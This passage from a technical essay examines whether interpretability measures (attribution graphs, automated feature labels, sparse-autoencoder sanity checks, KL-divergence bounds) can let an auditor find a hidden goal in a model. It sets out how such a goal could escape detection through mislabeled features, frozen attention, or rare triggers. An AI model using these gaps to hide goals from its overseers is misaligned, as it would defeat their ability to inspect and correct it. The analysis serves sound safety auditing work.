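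A partial circuit can still be useful to an auditor. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, read the examples on which each feature was active, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Disabling these raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. The researchers chose which features to disable without using any examples that separate gender from profession. But the unwanted signal affected nearly every input and its features were easy to recognize, and an auditor can't count on either being true of a hidden goal.

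### Attribution graphs

A circuit for a task requires a researcher to choose the task and collect examples of it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead trace how a model arrives at one output on one prompt. They mostly use a cross-layer transcoder for this, although per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons would also work. Since the features of a cross-layer transcoder also contribute to later layers, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over all the layers up to that one:

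$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

where *a*ₖ lists the strengths of the features at layer *k* and the matrix *W* turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. They estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a data-center chip, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

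The simplest test is to replace every MLP in the model with the transcoder and run the result. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. Even so, the features alone are clearly not an adequate substitute for the model.

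To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement. They add the remainder back at every layer and position as a fixed vector, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head attends to the same positions with the same weights as in the original run, and fix the scaling factors the model uses to normalize its activations. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same outputs as the original model on that prompt.

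This exact match is no evidence that the features explain the model's computation, because the match would be exact even if every feature were inactive and the error nodes carried the entire MLP output. How much the features explain depends on how much of that output the error nodes carry.

With attention and normalization fixed, the features affect each other linearly. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is the strength of *s* times a fixed weight, and the input to *t* is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between four kinds of node: prompt tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming arrows, because the method does not explain where the error comes from.

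### The replacement score and the graph completeness score

Both scores start from each node's share of another node's input. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all the arrows into a node and scale them to add up to 1. Let *A* be the matrix of these shares. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and summing over paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

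$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

Take a graph in which the output draws 80 percent of its input from feature A and 20 percent from an error node, and A draws 70 percent from the tokens and 30 percent from another error node. The only path from the tokens to the output goes through A, so

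$$\text{replacement}=0.8\times0.7=0.56$$

The output has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.8, which is its influence on the output. So

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.7}{1+0.8}=\frac{1.36}{1.8}\approx0.76$$

The missing 0.44 in the replacement score is the influence that traces back to an error node. The graph completeness score is higher because it counts the output's reliance on A as explained, even though part of A's input is unexplained.

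A simple relation connects the two scores. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error node. If *L* is the average number of arrows on these paths, weighted by their strength, then

$$1-\text{replacement}=L\times(1-\text{completeness})$$

In the example, every path has at least one arrow and 80 percent of the influence continues along a second, so *L* is 1.8, and 1.8 × 0.244 = 0.44. The replacement score therefore falls as explanations get longer, even if each step is equally well explained. If features supply 90 percent of the input at each of five successive steps, the completeness score is 0.90 but the replacement score is only 0.59.

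This helps to interpret the best-known comparison. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Transcoder | Graph completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | about 2.0 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | about 2.9 |

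At each step, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs explain nearly the same share of the input. If the cross-layer graph's paths were as long as the per-layer graph's, its replacement score would be about 0.43, so most of its advantage comes from shorter paths. These figures are for one prompt, but across 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the scores more than any other change Ameisen and colleagues tried.

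Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not be the paths that the model uses. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph collapses them into features at layer 1, which loses nothing if the model merely repeats the same information at each layer. But the per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. In that case, the cross-layer graph would score higher than the per-layer graph even though it describes the model less accurately.

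Another weakness is that the scores use absolute values, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the named features decided the outcome. Suppose one feature pushes the output up by 10, another pushes it down by 10, and an error node pushes it up by 1. The features account for 20 of the 21 units of influence, so the graph completeness and replacement scores can both be 0.95. But the two features cancel, and the error node alone determines which way the output moves. Ameisen and colleagues mention ignoring negative arrows instead, but that would still give the features 91 percent of the influence.

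### From the full graph to the diagram

Full graphs can have millions of arrows even for short prompts, so nobody reads them whole. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output and count whatever they have removed as error. For a prompt that the model completes with the last letters of an acronym, the graph completeness score fell as follows:

| Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
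|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published explanations are even smaller. Researchers group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize an arithmetic prompt as a math problem. This is a reasonable way to present a mechanism, but it means that only the large graph has a score. Marks and colleagues' figure of 0.21 suggests that the diagram's score could be low.

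### What frozen attention hides

Because the method freezes attention, it can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurs earlier in the text. It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

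The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the model correctly answers B, for 1945. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B next to the right option. It doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that information affects the output by determining where the model attends. Further experiments revealed three crucial features, active on correct answers, that the graph had not identified.

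Neither score falls when this happens. The frozen attention pattern is part of the weight on each arrow, not a node, so no error node represents the missing explanation. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still omit the step that decided the answer. For an auditor, this is worse than a large error node, which at least lowers the score.

The graphs could in principle be extended to attention. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends on a product of the activations at the two positions. If each activation is a sum of features and a remainder, the product is a sum over pairs of these terms, and each pair of features has its own share. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 but pointed out that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every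 head and every pair of positions. The remainder also affects both activations, so if features supplied 80 percent of the relevant part of each, pairs made up only of features would supply about 64 percent of the product. Several heads may also share one task, in which case the pairs for any single head could be misleading.

Inactive features cause a similar problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a well-known person, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but by default the graph includes only active features. A goal that worked by switching off a warning or a refusal could be missing from the graph for the same reason. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts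 about an invented one, which requires some idea of what to compare.

### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement, not the original model. The two match on the prompt, but they may respond differently when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disabling one feature at a time in the original model and measuring the effect on other features. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72.

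Some of that agreement follows from the method. Because attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is close to guaranteed, so only the indirect effects through other features are a real test. Setting a feature to zero was also often not enough to change the output meaningfully, and the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They suspect that such interventions capture a mechanism only incompletely, even when the features play the roles the graph gives them.

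A broader test applied the same small changes to the original model and to the replacement and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was already around 40 percent. The differences grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries matched the direction of the effects slightly less well and their size much less well, although they had better replacement and completeness scores. Choosing a dictionary by these scores alone could therefore lead to worse predictions of the effects of interventions.

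The scores are most useful when they are low. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and randomized the capitals in a request for password-stealing software, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. In this case, at least, it was obvious from the graph that the explanation was missing.

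## Whether the counted features are real and correctly labeled

Nearly all the scores described so far come from running the network on feature strengths, without using the features' labels. A feature with a wrong label therefore still counts as explained, like the mislabeled postmark direction in the insurer's network. So does a feature that corresponds to nothing the network represents, as long as it helps rebuild the activation. Both kinds of feature can mislead someone who audits a network by reading labels, even if the remainder is tiny.

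### Writing and scoring labels automatically

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this. For each feature, they collect passages that activate it and show 40 of them to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked. Llama writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second language model then receives only this description and some new passages, and has to work out where the feature is active. There are several versions of this test:

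- Simulation asks for a predicted strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- Detection asks only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- Fuzzing marks some tokens in a passage and asks whether the marks are in the right place.

Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages of text. The automatic scores agreed moderately well with these ratings, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

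A low score usually means a vague label. For example, one feature in the first layer of a model got a label that begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects". The label scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, where guessing would give about 0.5.

The label also depends on which passages the labeling model reads. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific labels that often failed on weaker activations. When they showed it passages from the whole range of strengths, it wrote labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much. A researcher who writes and tests labels using only the strongest passages won't discover the failures on weaker ones.

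Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. They therefore added an intervention score. To compute it, they strengthen a feature while the model writes and measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that another model assigns to the label. Features with low fuzzing scores showed a slight tendency toward higher intervention scores. Labels that describe effects are probably more important for an audit, since an unrecognized goal concerns what a computation does to the outputs, but most published labels describe only what activates a feature.

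### The most active features are the hardest to label

Researchers usually pick features at random and average their label scores. This gives the same weight to a feature that is active on every second token and to one that is active on one token in a million. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an extreme dictionary that would score well on this average. A version with the dimensions of GPT-2 small could have 65,536 features, of which 768 copy the 768 numbers of the activation. These 768 would be active on every token and have no describable meaning. Each of the other 64,768 would detect one pair of adjacent words and have a perfect label.

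The average label score is 98.8 percent, although the unlabelable 768 features do all the work of reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active:

$$\text{weighted score}=\frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where *fᵢ* is the share of tokens on which feature *i* is active and *sᵢ* is its label score. If one word-pair feature is active on each token, the weighted score is 1/769, or 0.13 percent.

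This dictionary is easy to reject because 769 active features per token is far too many, but real dictionaries have a milder form of the same problem. Smith and colleagues examined individual features in SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At every level of sparsity, the more often a feature was active, the lower its label score tended to be. Two standard SAE designs, TopK and JumpReLU (which gives each feature its own activation threshold), also produce some features that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable.

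Smith and colleagues changed the training penalty for JumpReLU so that it falls more heavily on very frequent features. This removed most of them and made reconstruction only slightly worse. They warn that the new penalty may merely have split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. But splitting alone would not change the frequency-weighted score, and theirs tended to improve, so splitting probably doesn't fully explain the result.

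Even the weighted score leaves out how much each feature affects the output. In the insurer's network, a feature for the letter's language could be active on every letter and have a perfect label without affecting any decision. An auditor would rather weight features by their effect on the behavior being audited, which requires intervening on each one.

### Running the network on the labels

A stricter test discards the original feature strengths and relies on the labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a transcoder for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder has 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token, and the automatic pipeline labeled each feature. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder, which computes feature strengths, with a language model that had access only to the labels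 and the text.

For each feature, Llama 3 8B read the label and a passage, and rated how strongly the last token of the passage fitted the label. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each, to get a predicted strength *ẑᵢ*. The decoder turned the 32 largest predictions into an MLP output:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }32}\hat z_i\,d_i+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b$$

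Here *dᵢ* is the output direction of feature *i*, *x* is the input to the MLP and *b* is a constant. The middle term is a linear shortcut that Paulo and Belrose built into the transcoder, and no label describes it. The rest of the network then ran as usual. They rewrote only one layer because they expected rewriting every MLP at once to make the model unusable. Even for one layer, testing 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

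Llama predicted far too much activity, so Paulo and Belrose calibrated its predictions separately for each feature. They kept the predictions in the same order but changed their values to match how often and how strongly the feature is active. If a feature is active on one of 1,000 tokens and Llama gives 200 of them a substantial rating, only the highest-rated token keeps a value above zero.

They compared the resulting losses with those of earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

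| What replaced the MLP | Share of Pythia's training data that gives a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real feature strengths | about 25% |
| Strengths predicted from labels, calibrated | 10–15% |
| Zeros | similar to the row above |
| Strengths predicted from labels, not calibrated | almost none |

Using the labels raised the loss about as much as setting the layer's output to zero. Paulo and Belrose call the two increases statistically similar in the abstract, and elsewhere in the paper they report a very slightly smaller increase with the labels. On a loss-recovered scale with zeros as the baseline, the labels would score roughly 0. When Paulo and Belrose replaced a random selection of features instead of the ones with the best labels, the loss rose more than it did with zeros. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results.

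The labels did beat zeros in one version, where Paulo and Belrose calibrated the predictions to the true distribution of each feature's strengths on the test passages. This calibration uses information from the network that a set of labels wouldn't contain. But the distribution doesn't show which tokens activate the feature, so the labels must have supplied some of that information. Paulo and Belrose expect that a larger calibration sample would have given the same improvement without using the test passages, but they didn't have the resources to check.

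They blame the failure mainly on labels that fit too many tokens. When a feature was inactive, Llama correctly recognized this about 80 percent of the time. Because 32,736 features are inactive on each token, a 20 percent error rate would make about 6,500 of them look active, compared with 32 that really are. Even a 1 percent error rate would produce more than 300 false positives. Calibration removes most of the false positives, but also many of the features that Llama had correctly predicted to be active.

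The ordinary label scores don't reveal this problem because the tests contain far too many active examples. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. On such a test, a label that matches every active example and wrongly matches 20 percent of inactive ones is right 90 percent of the time. But an average feature of this transcoder is active on only one token in 1,024. In ordinary text, the label would match about 205 inactive tokens for every active one. Only one match in 206 would be correct, so the label would be nearly useless as a replacement for the feature despite its 90 percent score.

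The experiment used single-sentence labels and Llama 3 8B, a weak reader by current standards, and a better reader might get more out of the same labels. Zeroing one of 12 MLPs also does fairly little damage, so "no better than zeros" means the network still worked but the labels added almost nothing. The experiment is still the most direct test of the step that other scores leave out.

### More detailed labels

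*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to narrow labels that fit too many tokens. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the network, and checks the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation and tries again. If several explanations survive, the final label lists them all.

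One feature in Qwen3-4B had a published label for English negative contractions with "n't". In tests, it did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the new label covers only "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, had a label about multithreading that mentioned locks. Tests confirmed that it responds to locks in several programming languages but not to a lock on a door. Both new labels would prevent the kind of false matches that ruined the rewriting experiment.

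Han and colleagues compared their labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public site for features, using 10 features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts activity on other texts. The results for the deepest layer they tested were:

| Model, layer 23 | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
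|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The new labels are much better instructions for activating a feature, but in two of the three models they are only slightly better at predicting when it will be active, which is what a replacement for the encoder needs to do. Neither measure involves feeding the predictions back into the network, so we don't know how much better these labels would do in Paulo and Belrose's test. Labeling this way is also expensive, because it takes several rounds of GPT-5 for each of 32,768 features.

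Natural language autoencoders avoid the problem of fixed labels by writing a new description for every activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the description has to be checked indirectly, by rebuilding the activation from it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a version for a Qwen model explains 70 percent of the variance on ordinary text, compared with 75 percent for one that Anthropic trained on about five times as much data.

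These figures are close to those for many SAEs, and here the words themselves carry the information. But the researchers train the writer and the reader together, so the two can come to use a phrase in a way that helps reconstruction but differs from how a person would understand it. A concept score can similarly leak information that the concept doesn't contain. The 70 percent therefore measures the text as the trained reader interprets it. To check for such differences in meaning, one could have a third model paraphrase the text before reconstruction and measure how much the score falls.

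### When the true features are known

A correct label is of little use if the feature is an artifact of the dictionary. There is no list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. Then they measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in each SAE's dictionary.

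In a version of the data where all the features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The plain TopK design recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it fixes the number of active features for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

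The other version made some features thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in language models. All four designs then explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The explained variance alone therefore could not distinguish the dictionary that recovered 43 percent of the features from the one that recovered 7 percent.

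The features' frequencies help explain how a dictionary can miss so much and still score well. Korznikov and colleagues spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, so the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1 percent.

How far this applies to real networks is debatable. The artificial features occur independently, whereas real ones are correlated and often nested, as "dog" is within "animal". Korznikov and colleagues reply that realistic data would only be harder. That isn't obvious, because their artificial data are unusually dense, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. Their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, about a third as dense. The artificial data also had no hierarchy for the Matryoshka SAE's nested design to exploit.

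They did run the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. Here, similarity is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match:

| Design | Variance, 20 active | Similarity, 20 active | Variance, 100 active | Similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
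| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

With 20 active features, variance explained ranks the designs in the same order as similarity, so it is somewhat useful for choosing between them. But it is a poor guide to how many features a dictionary has found. For example, BatchTopK with 100 active features and TopK with 20 explain almost the same variance, but their similarities are 0.49 and 0.64, respectively.

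Board games allow a test on real networks. A network that predicts moves in chess or Othello has to keep track of the board, so researchers can list in advance properties it should represent, such as a knight on f3. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, found that SAE features covered fewer of these properties than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled examples of each property. The labels give the probes an advantage, but their success shows that the information was there in a simple form, and the SAEs still had no clean feature for some of it.

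### Dictionaries with random parts

For ordinary language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They made three partly random versions of each SAE. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder is random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

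The best-known result concerns labels. The fully trained SAE had an average label score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.87 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the main text. Results on other tests, for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, were:

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
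| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept test picks the single feature that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so the random versions score nearly as well.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction learned in training. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still change the direction substantially. The soft-frozen SAE also has an ordinary trained encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature. The label test depends on those activations, so a high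 score isn't very surprising. A random encoder is the fairer comparison for labels, and only about 30 percent of its features had label scores above 0.7.

The editing test also separates the versions better than its raw scores suggest. It swaps feature values so that the model should, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, the random encoder 0.14 and the random decoder 0.05. At the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the test is almost useless. In Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scored 0.527, while one random dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485.

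Trained dictionaries contain more than chance would produce, but a label score of 0.9 is weak evidence that a particular feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three handicapped versions and report the difference in scores on each test.

### A goal under an innocent label

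An unrecognized goal could be in the explained part of a network under a harmless label. Suppose the insurer's dictionary is now complete and includes a feature for claimants who have complained before, who make up half of all claimants and whose claims the network refuses. Passages that activate this feature tend to quote a reference number, so the labeling model describes it as "quotes a reference number". Ninety percent of letters from people who have complained before quote one, compared with 10 percent of other letters.

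Variance explained and loss recovered are both 100 percent, and the label scores 90 percent on detection, but an auditor who reads the list finds nothing about complaints. Running the network on the label would reveal an error, because the network would then refuse people who quote a reference number, and its decisions would match the original ones on only 90 percent of letters. It wouldn't reveal what the feature tracks. To find that out, somebody has to think of complaints as a possible explanation and write a letter with a reference number from a person who has never complained. If reference numbers and complaints always occurred together in the test letters, even the rewriting test would find no error.

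A correct label can be just as unhelpful, because describing what activates a feature doesn't explain what the network uses it for. "The claimant has complained before" accurately describes what activates the feature, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature to write a more apologetic reply, as a reader might assume. Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature at all, even if words describe it well.

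The goal might also have no feature of its own. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). A linear probe on the activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets and jailbreaks. No single SAE feature separated them as well, even on the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features did on the training examples, but they were noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests.

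The SAE's reconstruction lost some of the information about harmful intent. A probe trained on the reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activation when the test requests resembled the training ones, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new kinds of request. Most of the information was in the reconstruction but not under any one label. Smith and colleagues aren't sure why. The SAE may have failed to learn a feature that the model has, or harmful intent may be a mixture of many things that the model never represents as one concept.

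In either case, someone could read 20 accurate labels and not realize that together they identify harmful requests. The probe worked because Smith and colleagues already knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labeled examples of it. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody has recognized has no such examples.

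## Rare inputs and how much the remainder could control

Completeness scores are averages over inputs, so an unexplained computation that is active on very few inputs hardly lowers the score, even if it determines the output on those inputs. A hidden goal could easily work this way, for example if a model pursued it only when the input contained a certain phrase.

### A concept set that is right 9,999 times in 10,000

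Suppose the insurer's network now bases its decision on whether a letter includes a receipt, and half of the letters do. It assigns a probability of 99 percent to "approved" if there is a receipt and to "refused" if there isn't. The concept set contains only the receipt direction, correctly labeled. A second direction, which nobody has found, is active on one letter in 10,000 and reverses the decision. The two directions are perpendicular and equally strong when active.

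The loss calculation assumes that the recorded reply is always the one to which the intact network assigns the higher probability, and it uses a random guess between the two replies as the baseline.

| Measure | All letters | Letters on which the hidden direction is active |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 99.96% | 20% |
| Normalized agreement | 0.9998 | −1 |
| Loss recovered | 99.93% | −573% |
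| KL divergence | 0.00045 nats | 4.5 nats |

The receipt alone predicts the network's decision on 9,999 of 10,000 letters, so normalized agreement is (0.9999 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.9998. The loss rises only from 0.01005 to 0.01051 nats, compared with 0.693 for guessing. But the named concept predicts the wrong reply for every letter in the last column.

If the reversals are misconduct and the files contain the replies the claimants should have received, loss recovered is even higher, at 100.07 percent.

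The researcher may also never see one of these letters. A test set of 10,000 letters has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and a 95 percent chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 letters. Someone who knew what activates the direction could write such a letter immediately, but the researcher doesn't know what activates it.

### From a KL divergence to a limit on behavior

A small measured gap does limit what the remainder can do. Write *p* for the intact network's probabilities over its possible outputs and *q* for those of the spliced network, which runs without the remainder. The total variation distance between them is the most by which the probability of any set of outputs can change:

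$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\max_A\left|p(A)-q(A)\right|=\frac12\sum_v\left|p(v)-q(v)\right|$$

The set *A* can be any behavior visible in the outputs, such as refusing a claim. If the distance is 0.01, removing the remainder changes the probability of a refusal by at most one percentage point. The same limit applies to every other such behavior, including ones nobody has thought of, so this distance is useful in searching for an unrecognized goal. On the letters with a reversed decision, the distance is 0.98.

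Researchers who compare outputs usually report the KL divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts one into the other:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

At a position where the KL divergence is 0.2 nats, the bound is √0.1, or about 0.32, so the remainder could be changing the probability of some behavior by up to 32 percentage points. The inequality also holds for averages over inputs. In the insurer's case, it limits the average distance to 0.015, although the true average is only about 0.0001.

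Markov's inequality limits how many inputs could be badly affected. The share of inputs on which a nonnegative quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. By Pinsker's inequality, changing the probability of any behavior by 50 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at least 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 nats. With an average of 0.2 nats, up to 40 percent of inputs could have such a change. With the insurer's average of 0.00045 nats, at most 9 letters in 10,000 could, and the actual number is 1 in 10,000.

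Language models produce many tokens in a row, and small changes add up. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the total for an output of *T* tokens:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{y_{<t}\sim P}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

*P* and *Q* are the two networks' probabilities for whole outputs, and *y* with the subscript <*t* is the text before token *t*, written by the intact network. The total is simply the sum of the average divergences at each token. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, it gives these limits:

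| KL divergence per token (nats) | Largest change over one token | Largest change over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | no useful limit |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% | no useful limit |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 1% |

So a KL divergence of 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token is small enough to keep the remainder's effect on a 10,000-token run below one percentage point. The good SAE in the earlier example had a loss gap of 0.2 nats, which is ten million times larger, although a loss gap equals the KL divergence on average only for text the model wrote itself. When a model is evenly split between two words, 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats corresponds to a change of about 0.0004 in the difference between their logits.

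This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A larger divergence could come mostly from harmless word choices, such as "begin" instead of "start". A rare reversal is also easier to detect than the bound implies. If the remainder reversed one decision in 1 percent of runs, as it does in the insurer's letters, the average divergence would be about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token, more than 200 times the sufficient level.

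But the level can't be raised for every case. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 tokens, the remainder's only effect is to shift the probability of one outcome from 50 to 51 percent at a single token. The divergence at that token is 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ averaged over the run. The outcome's probability has changed by one percentage point, which is almost exactly the most the bound allows.

The 1 percent limit applies to the average over prompts, so individual prompts can exceed it. Even at 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token, Markov's inequality allows a change of 50 percentage points or more on up to one prompt in 2,500.

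The limit also holds only for the kinds of input on which the researcher measured the divergence, and measuring it this precisely takes a lot of text. A trigger that causes a divergence of 4.5 nats could occur once in 225 million tokens without pushing the average above 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. To be 95 percent confident that the trigger is no more common than that, the researcher would have to check about 675 million tokens without finding it. Splicing also preserves any goal in a mislabeled feature, so such a goal doesn't contribute to the divergence.

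### A certificate for the average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a guarantee of a more modest kind for SAEs on three models, the largest of which is Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictions to prove something about the model itself. Their bound on the model's average loss is

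$$R(M)\le R(h_G)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta$$

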